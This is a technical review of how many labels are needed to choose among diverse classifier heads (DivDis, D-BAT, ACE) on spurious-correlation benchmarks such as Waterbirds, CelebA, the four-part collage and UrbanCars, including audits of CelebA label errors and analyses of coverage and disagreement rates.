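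- The two features give different labels on much of the pool. In Waterbirds-CC and MNIST-CIFAR, they do so on about half of it. If this share falls, random querying needs proportionally more labels, and active querying can run out of disagreement points.
- The intended feature is one of the two. Every benchmark meets this condition, because its designers chose both features. Where it fails, extra labels can only identify the better of two wrong heads.
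- The network can learn both features. Lee and colleagues made this harder in one version of the toy problem by adding noise, so that the intended boundary misclassified some source points. DivDis still found that boundary. If the intended head is weak, the accuracy gap shrinks and the count rises.
- The answer file is accurate. A formula sets the labels in the toy problem, so they contain no errors. Waterbirds has some mislabelled species, and CelebA has many more errors. Random errors raise the count, while errors that follow a pattern can favour the wrong head however many labels there are.
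- There are as many heads as explanations. The two-head tasks meet this condition if they really have two explanations. With too few heads, one head may mix several features or the intended feature may be missing. With too many, the best two may be nearly identical and hard to rank.

Having more than two classes is not a serious problem in itself. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on handwritten digits in which each of the ten digits had its own colour. On test images with random colours, ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy and D-BAT reached 90.2%. If one head follows the digit and another follows the colour, a label on almost any image where they disagree tells them apart, just as it would with two classes.

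D-BAT's results on Office-Home, an image dataset with 65 kinds of item, look very different. The dataset has no planted pair of competing features, and D-BAT's better model reached 51.1% accuracy, against 50.4% for ordinary training. If D-BAT's two candidate models were also that close, choosing between them would hardly matter.

### Four features in one image

The collage task, which Teney and colleagues introduced in 2021, has four explanations. Each image is a two-by-two grid with a handwritten digit from MNIST, a photographed house number from SVHN, an item of clothing from FashionMNIST and a small photograph from CIFAR. All four parts predict the same binary label in the source data, but they are unrelated in the pool.

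Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on this task with two heads and with four. They tested every head on each part and reported the best head's accuracy on that part. The ceiling in the table below is their upper bound for each part. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement over 50% that four heads achieved.

| Part of the image | Two heads | Four heads | Ceiling | Share of possible improvement |
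|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99% |
| SVHN | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% | 63% |
| FashionMNIST | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% | 59% |
| CIFAR | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% | 18% |

If the CIFAR part is the intended feature, the best of four heads is right 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No number of labels could lead to a better choice than that head. If the other heads are at chance, the bound in Proposition 1 is about 8,800 random labels to find the best head reliably, for a gain of 3.4 percentage points. If one head were at the ceiling, the bound would fall to about 290.

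If the digit is the intended feature, one of the same four heads is almost perfect, and a handful of labels would be enough to identify it. The number of labels needed therefore depends on which feature the designers intended, even when the data and heads stay the same.

The two-head results also suggest that with too few heads, one head can account for more than one feature. The parts are unrelated in the test images, so a head that predicts the digit with 98.1% accuracy can predict any other part with at most 51.9% accuracy. The other head must therefore account for both the 66.5% on house numbers and the 62.5% on clothing, either because it mixed the two features or because it learned different ones in different training runs.

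Low resolution doesn't seem to be the main reason for the poor CIFAR result. Each part of the original collage is only 8 pixels wide, but when Lee and colleagues doubled the resolution, four heads still reached only 52.7%. On MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit was the only competing feature, DivDis exceeded 75%. The collage network's small size, about 3,500 parameters, may also have contributed to the poor result.

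Using more models helped. Teney and colleagues' method reached 58.4% on the CIFAR part with 16 separate models, and 60.8% when Lee and colleagues reimplemented it. But the method failed on the higher-resolution images, where it learned little except the digit.

Lee and colleagues say that using the correct number of heads is crucial for DivDis. That number is easy to choose for a collage of four known parts, but a user with a new dataset usually won't know it. Using the exact number may matter less when the features are equally easy to learn. On a toy problem with three input features, DivDis with two, three or five heads produced classifiers that relied more on individual features than independently trained ones did.

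### When the rival head is not clean

In CelebA-CC-1, lipstick is the spurious feature for an open mouth, but the second head doesn't have to detect lipstick itself and could use gender or heavy makeup instead.

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) checked CelebA's labels in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. Of the 10,136 images they used to compare duplicates, 5,648 are labeled as women, 4,882 as wearing lipstick and 4,008 as wearing heavy makeup. If nearly everyone labeled as wearing lipstick is also labeled as a woman, the gender and lipstick labels agree on about 92% of these images.

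Despite this apparent violation of the two-explanation design, selection needs only one head close to the intended classifier and another that is clearly worse on the pool. A label counts against the worse head equally whether the head's error comes from relying on lipstick, gender or makeup.

The chosen head in CelebA-CC-1 had an average accuracy of 90.8%. If the other head used a mixture of features and matched ordinary training's 70.9%, and the two heads' errors were independent, the better head would be right on about 80% of the points where they disagreed. Choosing between the heads with 15 random labels from those points would then give the wrong one only 0.4% of the time.

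The same calculation is less reassuring for CelebA-CC-2, which pairs "attractive" with smiling. DivDis averaged 79.5% accuracy and ordinary training 73.1%. If the other head matched ordinary training, the better one would be right on only 59% of the examples where they disagree, and 15 labels would pick the wrong head about a quarter of the time. That mistake would lower accuracy by about six percentage points. Even when the competing rule is perfectly clear, the two heads can be too close in accuracy for 15 labels to separate them reliably.

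Spurious features that correlate with each other may also be less of a problem. If one head followed gender and the other followed lipstick, their predictions would agree on most of the pool, so their mutual information would be high and the DivDis loss would penalize them. Gender, makeup and lipstick therefore act somewhat like a single explanation. Several unrelated spurious features are harder to handle, because heads that follow two of them already satisfy the loss.

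The final test is less informative when the rival explanation is unclear. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA-CC-1 uses groups defined by lipstick, so it could miss a head that relies on something else, such as smiling. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues more generally that evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and do not establish that it uses meaningful features.

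### Datasets with several spurious features

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, object that Waterbirds and similar datasets contain only one planted spurious feature. Their alternative, UrbanCars, has two. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The spurious features are the background, which is urban or country, and an object beside the car, such as a stop sign or a cow.

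In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither does in 0.25%. The test set contains all eight combinations of car, background and object equally often.

A completely correlated version would keep only the training images in which all the features match. If DivDis had a balanced pool and produced three perfect heads, one for each feature, at least two of them would disagree on 75% of the pool. A label on a random disagreement point would rule out only one wrong head two-thirds of the time and both the rest of the time. After four labels, the chance that a wrong head survived would be 2.5%, so a third explanation alone barely raises the number of labels needed.

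With only two heads, however, DivDis could learn the background and the object, since these are independent in the pool. Each head would be right about half of the cars. Labeling sixteen points where the heads disagree would still produce a winner, and by luck it would be right on about 60% of those sixteen on average.

Ordinary networks rely heavily on these extra features. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that ordinary training on UrbanCars gave 97.6% average accuracy but 28.4% worst-group accuracy. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, used the same training setup on several datasets and found worst-group accuracies of 74.1% on Waterbirds and 20.0% on UrbanCars.

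Li and colleagues also found that many methods reduced reliance on one spurious feature but increased it on another, hence the comparison with the arcade game. Alavi explains this with a simplified linear model, in which each feature casts a vote for a label and the votes have different weights. For a given image, let s be the weight of the intended feature, A the total weight of the spurious features that point to the correct label and B the total weight of those that point to the wrong one. The classifier is right when

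s + A − B > 0.

Suppose that a classifier gives the intended feature weight 2, the background weight 3 and a watermark weight 4. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the prediction is correct. Training the classifier to ignore the background lowers the total to 2 − 4 = −2, which makes the prediction wrong. In the worst case, where both spurious features are misleading, the same training raises the total from −5 to −2, but the prediction is still wrong.

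Alavi found the same pattern on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. Training on images with randomised backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But on images where only the watermark was misleading, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

Alavi's method edits images and trains one classifier, so these experiments do not measure how many labels it takes to choose a head. They do suggest how a few labels could mislead someone choosing between these two classifiers. Labels on images where only the watermark is misleading would favour the ordinary classifier, while labels on images where both features are misleading would strongly favour the other.

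Another of Alavi's experiments tested whether a network learns the intended feature. The task was to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted clues (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating). An ordinary network trained from scratch reached 99.2% accuracy on images like its training data and 0.0% on the worst group. Retraining only its last layer on edited images raised worst-group accuracy to 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. Alavi concludes that the original network had never represented the animal.

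DivDis trains the shared network along with its heads, so this result does not apply to it directly. The result does suggest that adding new heads to a finished network and using labels to choose among them may not produce a good classifier. With a pretrained network, retraining the last layer worked much better, reaching 95.7% accuracy on the worst group of the watermarked Waterbirds.

The number of spurious features can also be unknown. Li and colleagues found that many carton photographs in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Nobody had planted the watermark in the carton photographs as a clue, so someone choosing a number of heads for ImageNet would have had no reason to count it. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts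 at once, adds that the effects of interactions between shortcuts are still unknown.

*Spawrious* (2023) instead criticizes pairing one spurious feature with one label as overly simplistic. In its many-to-many tasks, a group of classes appears with a group of backgrounds during training, and the test data reverses the pairing. The background therefore only narrows the label to a group of classes. A head that used only the background could not fit the source labels, so even a bad head must have learned part of the intended feature.

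These tasks are also hard for methods that have more information than DivDis. On the hard versions, Alavi measured Group DRO's worst-group accuracy at 80.1% when each background was paired with one class, but 40.2% in the many-to-many task. The best tested method reached 46.5% on the many-to-many task. If DivDis's heads performed about as well as these methods, better selection would not help much.

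### Errors in the CelebA labels

The label in CelebA-CC-1 is whether the mouth is slightly open. Two people working with Wu and colleagues independently judged 1,000 images and disagreed on only 17. But the labels that come with the dataset are often wrong. In samples of about 500 images each, 20.9% of the "not open" labels were wrong, compared with 1.6% of the "open" labels.

The abstract of the same paper reverses these two rates, but the corrected dataset supports the figures above. The number of mouths labelled open rose from 97,942 to 127,932, so many images must originally have been wrongly labelled "not open". The increase is 29% of the original "not open" labels, more than the sample suggests. Part of the difference may come from the semi-automatic correction process or from the detailed definition, which counts a mouth as open if it holds a straw or cigarette.

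If the errors in the sample are typical, the dataset marks about 18% of open mouths as not open. Suppose we are choosing between a perfect mouth head and a lipstick head, and every queried image shows an open mouth. Using one label, we would then choose the wrong head 18% of the time, but using 15 labels, we would do so only about 0.3% of the time. A budget of 16 labels is large enough to tolerate errors at this rate if they are otherwise random.

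However, these errors are not random. Wu and colleagues trained four networks on the original labels, and all of them matched the original test labels about 94% of the time. If the errors were random, at the rate found in the sample, even a perfect mouth classifier would have matched only about 88% of those labels. The same networks were right only 85% to 86% of the time on the corrected test labels, because they had learned the mistakes.

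On CelebA-CC-1, the head chosen by DivDis matched the original labels 90.8% of the time on average, while networks trained on the corrected labels matched the original ones only 85% to 86% of the time. Selection could therefore favour a head that had learned the labelling company's habits over one that judged mouths more accurately. The 16 labels still rule out a head that relies on lipstick, but the head they select follows the original labels, which may differ from what a user means by an open mouth.

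The labels in the other CelebA-CC tasks are less clear-cut. The table compares disagreement between the two annotators with the average accuracy that Lee and colleagues report for DivDis.

| Task | Label | Images with disagreement, out of 1,000 | DivDis average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open | 17 | 90.8% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy makeup | 181 | 84.8% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | 299 | 80.6% |
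| CelebA-CC-2 | "Attractive" | 377 | 79.5% |

Across the four tasks, accuracy falls as disagreement rises. Four tasks are too few to establish a cause, but inconsistent labels would limit the accuracy of any head. They would also raise the number of labels needed by a user who did the labeling. If a user's view of who is attractive differed from the answer file on 38% of images, a head that should win 90% of the votes would win only about 60%. With fifteen labels, the user would then pick the wrong head more than a fifth of the time.

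The spurious features can be unclear too. The two annotators disagreed about high cheekbones on 512 of the 1,000 images, so they agreed no more often than if they had tossed coins. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA-CC-3 depends on this attribute, so the groups it uses may not mean much to a person.

Other audits agree that CelebA has many errors, although they measure different things. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and finds that inconsistent labelling makes reliable predictions impossible for several attributes. Thyagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, estimate that more than 30,000 images, about 15% of the dataset, have incorrect tags. *MAAD-Face* (2020) compares individual labels with human judgements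 and finds that 85% of the labels are correct, but it treats such figures as rough indicators.

### From benchmark counts to other tasks

The argument for expecting similar counts elsewhere has several premises. The cases above count against different ones.

| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| On the benchmarks, at most 16 actively queried labels picked the better of two heads | None of these cases |
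| They were enough because the better head won most of the votes | Possibly CelebA-CC-2, where the gap may be small |
| Training on a new task will also produce a head close to the intended classifier | The CIFAR part of the collage; many-to-many Spawrious, if DivDis does no better than other methods |
| The user will train enough heads to cover the explanations | The collage with two heads; the unexpected ImageNet watermark |
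| The labelled points will favour the head that is better overall | Watermarked Waterbirds, where the better classifier depends on the kind of image |
| When two heads disagree, one of them will be right | MultiNLI-CC and other tasks with more than two labels |
| The labels will record what the user means | The CelebA audits |

If these premises all hold, about 16 labels should also be enough on the new task. The premise about training is the most important, because extra labels can't make up for a missing head. Most failures of the other premises only increase the number of labels needed or reduce the benefit of choosing well. The table omits the uncertainty about which attribute a rival head follows in CelebA-CC-1 because it contradicts none of these premises.

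Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can perform poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. By that standard, Waterbirds-CC is a reasonable guide for a yes-or-no task with one suspected spurious feature and a pretrained network, while the collage is probably a better guide for a task with several unrelated clues.

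Still, a controlled test with two explanations is a sensible place to start. The researchers know both features, so they can check whether selection found the better head and whether that head is any good. On a natural dataset with many unknown features, it would be hard to tell whether a poor result came from training, selection or the labels. The tests also show that the idea can work, since very few labels were enough to find a usable bird classifier on Waterbirds-CC.

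Some real problems resemble this design. In the chest X-ray task, the main suspected problem is that a classifier detects the treatment drain instead of the disease. Lee and colleagues again used two heads and 16 labels, and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For patients with no drain, DivDis raised AUC from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737, a much smaller gain than on the completely correlated benchmarks.

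## Whether the intended classifier is among the heads

When a chosen head does badly, the cause may be a poor choice or a poor set of heads. The two add up:

error of the chosen head = error of the best head + accuracy lost in selection.

More selection labels can shrink only the last term. A set of heads has coverage if at least one is close to the intended classifier, so that the best head has a small error. Coverage depends on training, the network and the target pool.

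In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Harold Benoit and colleagues study whether the heads include the intended classifier. They assume an oracle picks the best head, so their results don't account for errors in choosing one.

### How often the explanations disagree in the pool

The toy problem has a horizontal spurious boundary and a vertical intended one. D-BAT finds the intended boundary if the two boundaries disagree on the whole pool, and DivDis finds it if they disagree on half.

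Benoit and colleagues also work out what happens in between, for the version of DivDis that trains its heads in sequence. The first head is the horizontal boundary. The second must agree with it on exactly half of the pool, because that makes the two independent. If the explanations disagree on more than half, the second head can reach this balance only by copying some of the first head's mistakes. For a disagreement rate d between 0.5 and 1, its boundary makes an angle with the horizontal of

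90° − arctan[ (2d − 1) / d ].

The accuracies in this table follow from the geometry:

| Disagreement rate in the pool | Angle of the second boundary | Accuracy of the second head on the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90° (intended) | 100% |
| 0.75 | 56° | 83% |
| 1 | 45° | 75% |

In the last row, one label is enough to choose the second head, because it is right wherever the two heads disagree. But that head is still wrong on a quarter of the square, and a thousand more labels wouldn't change the choice.

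At a disagreement rate of 0.5, D-BAT's second head is the exact opposite of the first. Each is right on half of the square, so labels give no reason to prefer either. In theory, even a small region where the explanations agree is enough to cause this, but when Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers, the boundary turned gradually. With a small neural network, D-BAT misclassified some of the source data at disagreement rates of both 0.5 and 0.75.

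They then varied how often digit and vehicle disagreed in the MNIST-CIFAR pool. D-BAT was again most accurate when the two always disagreed, and DivDis when they disagreed half the time. At other rates, a method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Replacing the vehicles with coats and dresses gave a similar pattern. As the disagreement rate approached zero, both methods fell to chance, since no pool image could then separate the explanations.

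Tuning the disagreement weight did not remove the problem. Benoit and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the best weight for each pool, and each method still performed best at the same rate. Training more heads did not make up the loss either.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. These are average accuracies:

| Disagreement rate in the pool | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
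|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Accuracy changed by less than two points between rates of 0.5 and 1, so the 30-point drop is not a good estimate for every dataset. Using a pool with no disagreement lowered accuracy by about ten points or more.

Benoit and colleagues suggest either estimating the disagreement rate and mixing the two losses to match, or collecting a pool with a suitable rate. Both are hard for a user who does not yet know the competing explanations.

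### Why disagreement does not guarantee a good head

A pool of n images has 2ⁿ possible yes-or-no labellings. A sufficiently flexible network could fit the source data and still produce any of these labellings, so heads can disagree even if none of them follows a meaningful feature.

Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues shows how badly this can go. There can be 2n − 1 heads, every two of which agree on at most half of the pool, without a single one being more accurate than chance. With four images, that means seven heads. Suppose the correct label is 0 for every image:

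| Head | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The general proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of 2n strings of zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half of their n places. Swapping 0 and 1 at the same place in every string doesn't change how many places any two strings differ in. Such swaps can turn one string into the correct labelling, and each of the other 2n − 1 strings is then right in at most half of its places.

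The proposition is stated for pools of any size, but these codes exist only for some sizes, such as powers of two. With three images, at most four labellings can all differ from each other in at least two places, so the five heads that the formula gives cannot exist. This hardly weakens the argument, since most real pools contain a large subset of a suitable size.

The proposition shows that bad sets of heads exist, but training may not find them, because networks learn some patterns much more easily than others. Benoit and colleagues used an agreement score to measure how easily networks learn the pattern a head follows. They trained two new networks on the labels that the head produced, then checked how often the new networks agreed on unseen images. A high score means that the pattern is easy to learn.

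On a task made from CIFAR-10 photographs, the correct labels scored 0.83 and random labels scored 0.63. D-BAT's heads scored 0.82 and DivDis's scored 0.81, so both methods had learned real patterns. But these were mostly the wrong patterns, so D-BAT reached only 60.1% accuracy and DivDis only 57.3%.

Pretraining a network, or training it first on another, usually larger dataset, can change which patterns it finds. On Waterbirds, pretraining on ImageNet raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3% and D-BAT's from 25.3% to 59.1%. The agreement scores fell only slightly.

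### Sensitivity to the network

Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, the dataset with 65 kinds of item. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are image architectures, and SwAV, SimCLRv2, MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways of pretraining without labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home, in percent. The figures are for D-BAT's second model and DivDis's better head.

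| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
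| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, robust to small image changes | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, labelled ImageNet | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

The ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images was best for both methods on Waterbirds-CC, but the ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining was best on Office-Home. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis scored only 22.7% with that ViT-B/16, about ten points below ordinary training. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered the score by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset.

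The Waterbirds-CC results are better evidence about coverage than the Office-Home results, because Waterbirds-CC has a known spurious feature. On Office-Home, ordinary accuracy varied greatly between networks, and the accuracy of D-BAT and DivDis mostly varied with it. Much of that variation probably reflects how well each network recognises household objects in general.

### More heads

Training more heads might seem an obvious way to improve coverage. Benoit and colleagues tested this using the second-best network for each method and dataset, to see whether extra heads could close the gap to the best network. The table gives the accuracy of the best head, in percent:

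| Dataset and method | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

The D-BAT figures cannot fall as models are added, because the earlier models stay in the set. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models each reached only about 45%. DivDis trains all its heads together, so adding heads can make the best one worse.

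DivDis's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC fell with 64 heads, probably because the loss averages over every pair of heads. 64 heads form 2,016 pairs, so one pair that behaves identically barely affects the average. Benoit and colleagues found signs of this problem above eight heads and suggest penalising the most similar pair instead of averaging over all pairs.

According to Proposition 1 of Lee and colleagues, the number of selection labels grows slowly with the number of heads when the accuracy gap is fixed. But extra heads are useful only if one of them is better than the best existing head. This was the case on the collage task, which has four explanations. Waterbirds-CC has two, so two good heads would already cover them.

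### The same training data with a different pool

The best network can also depend on the pool. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two classes of five and found two spurious rules for labeling the same photographs. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network with no special structure for images, found one rule easier to learn, and a ResNet-18 found the other easier.

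The source data contained only photographs on which both spurious rules gave the correct label, so each network's first D-BAT model should learn the rule that suits that network. The second model should then contradict that rule on the pool, so its labels will all be correct only if the rule is always wrong there.

Benoit and colleagues built two pools from the same dataset. In each, one spurious rule was always wrong and the other was right half the time. They kept the source data fixed and tested on new images resembling the pool:

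| Rule that is always wrong in the pool | D-BAT with an MLP | D-BAT with a ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the MLP learns easily | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one the ResNet-18 learns easily | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Changing the pool therefore reversed which network worked. Mixing the two pools in different proportions moved the advantage steadily from one network to the other. Replacing the MLP with a vision transformer produced a less extreme reversal, with the transformer reaching 76.4% on its favourable pool and 68.1% on the other.

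Benoit and colleagues designed these pools to make one network fail, so such complete reversals may be rare in practice. They tested only D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly. The experiment still shows that a network chosen on one pool may need retesting on another, which could require more target labels.

Later work has not settled how to produce useful diversity in general. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) reports large benefits on ImageNet from making models disagree on hard training examples, without a separate pool of examples. But these benefits come from combining the models' predictions or weights, so they do not show whether any one model was close to the intended classifier. If a spurious feature predicts every source label, the hard examples may not contradict it.

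*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (August 2026) raises a similar objection to methods that give extra weight to earlier models' mistakes, which is that on MNIST-CIFAR there may be no mistakes to learn from. It describes finding a general way to encourage diversity in individual models as still an open problem.

### ACE and selective disagreement

DivDis and D-BAT depend on a particular disagreement rate. ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, addresses this by encouraging disagreement only on the most disputed part of the pool.

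Suppose there are two heads and two labels. For each pool image, ACE estimates the probability that head 1 predicts 0 and head 2 predicts 1, and the probability of the reverse. It ranks the images by these probabilities and keeps the top k. If the current predictions on a selected image lean toward 0 for head 1 and 1 for head 2, its loss is

−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two heads' probabilities. This loss is close to zero only when both heads are confident in their conflicting predictions. The other pool images add nothing, so the heads remain free to agree on them.

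ACE sets k from an assumed lower bound on the disagreement rate. With a bound of 0.1 and a batch of 64 pool images, it selects about six. ACE raises the bound from zero during training so that the heads do not have to disagree on many images before they have learned anything.

Daniels and colleagues justify this by asking when a loss is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that a perfect set of heads achieves the lowest possible value. ACE meets this condition whenever the assumed bound is no higher than the true rate, because there are then enough real disagreements to fill the k places, and perfect heads have zero loss on them. If the bound is too high, some of the k places go to images on which the correct explanations agree, and ACE penalises perfect heads for agreeing there.

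D-BAT's loss is proper only if the explanations disagree on every pool image. For DivDis, the explanations have to be independent. If the intended feature predicts 0 on a share a of the pool and the spurious feature predicts 0 on a share b, independence requires a disagreement rate of

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

This equals 0.5 if either feature splits the pool evenly, but other pools can give very different values. Daniels and colleagues calculated it for the pools they built from CelebA-CC, with hair colour and gender, and from their two-label version of MultiNLI-CC:

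| Actual disagreement rate | Rate needed for independence, CelebA-CC | Rate needed for independence, MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

On CelebA-CC, the assumption behind DivDis therefore fits best at a rate of 0.75 rather than 0.5, and is nearly correct at 1. At a rate of 1, one feature predicts 0 for about 98% of the pool and the other for about 2%, so they would nearly always disagree even by chance. If Benoit and colleagues used similarly unbalanced pools, this may help explain why DivDis lost so little accuracy on CelebA at that rate.

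A proper loss is necessary for reliably finding the right heads, but it isn't sufficient. For example, ordinary training on the source labels is proper because perfect heads fit those labels, but two copies of the spurious classifier also fit them.

### Tests at different disagreement rates

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE with assumed bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, along with DivDis and D-BAT. They used pools with true disagreement rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and ran each test with three random seeds. The six datasets were a version of the toy problem, MNIST-CIFAR, digits paired with clothing, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the two-label MultiNLI-CC. Every method had two heads, and the main score combined accuracy on the intended feature with accuracy on the spurious one.

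ACE did better than the earlier methods when its bound was correct and fairly close to the true rate. DivDis and D-BAT did worse as the rate moved away from the one their losses assume. This agrees with the results of Benoit and colleagues and extends them to language data. Daniels and colleagues report the accuracies for individual datasets as curves, which show that ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy across the tested rates on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC.

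On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis's heads followed the intended feature more accurately than the spurious one, even though the source labels fit both equally well and ordinary training favours the spurious one. A user who wants only the intended classifier might therefore do better with DivDis than the combined score suggests.

ACE can either select a fixed number of images for each direction of disagreement or rank both directions together. Separate selection worked better on the three balanced artificial datasets, and combined ranking on the three realistic ones. Daniels and colleagues report the version that suited each dataset, so a user would need some idea of how balanced the pool is to choose between them.

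They also tested the original Waterbirds, with both heads learning from the same bird labels. The ranges are standard deviations:

| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
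| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

With a bound of 0.5, which is the true disagreement rate in this pool, ACE covered both features far better than DivDis. Its three-point lead in accuracy on the worst group of birds is small compared with the variation between DivDis runs. With a bound of 0.1, which was correct but loose, ACE's worst-group accuracy was 17 points lower and barely above that of ordinary training.

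In another version of the test, the second head learned from background labels instead of bird labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds then rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because its first model learned a cleaner background rule for the second to contradict. This helps only if someone knows the spurious feature and has labelled it.

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations of ACE. It is sensitive to its assumed bound, and their procedure for choosing the bound takes many training runs. Its heads can also learn to disagree because of an unrelated feature while still fitting the source data. For example, a head could reverse its old rule on the pool, as D-BAT's second model can. To discourage this, they suggest making the network represent source and pool images more similarly. ACE relaxes the assumption about how often explanations disagree, but it still cannot guarantee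 that one of its heads is the intended classifier.

### More data without more variation

More training data does not necessarily improve coverage either. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study training data from several labelled environments, such as photographs from different places. The intended features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the spurious features may change.

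They measure the variation between environments by γ, which is zero if the spurious features have the same average relation to the intended ones everywhere and grows as the environments differ. In their main model, no amount of data can identify the intended features if γ is zero, because the environments then all have the same distribution and every possible set of features looks equally stable.

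When the environments do vary, and in enough different directions, the number of examples needed from each one is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the total number of features, k is the number of dimensions that the intended ones occupy and E is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the amount of data needed.

In a test on artificial data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of intended features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. These comparisons had different starting points, so they do not show exactly how the benefit of more variation compares with that of more data.

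Zhou and colleagues found improvements on Waterbirds and CelebA too. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with ordinary training rose from 68% to 84% in the setting they call more diverse. But that setting also had a weaker spurious correlation, which would by itself make the task easier.

The theory assumes linear relations, normally distributed features, and labels in every environment, so it does not apply directly to DivDis, D-BAT or ACE. But they face the same basic limit, because they rely on the pool for the missing variation. In the cow example, a larger pool will not help if it also contains only cows on grass.

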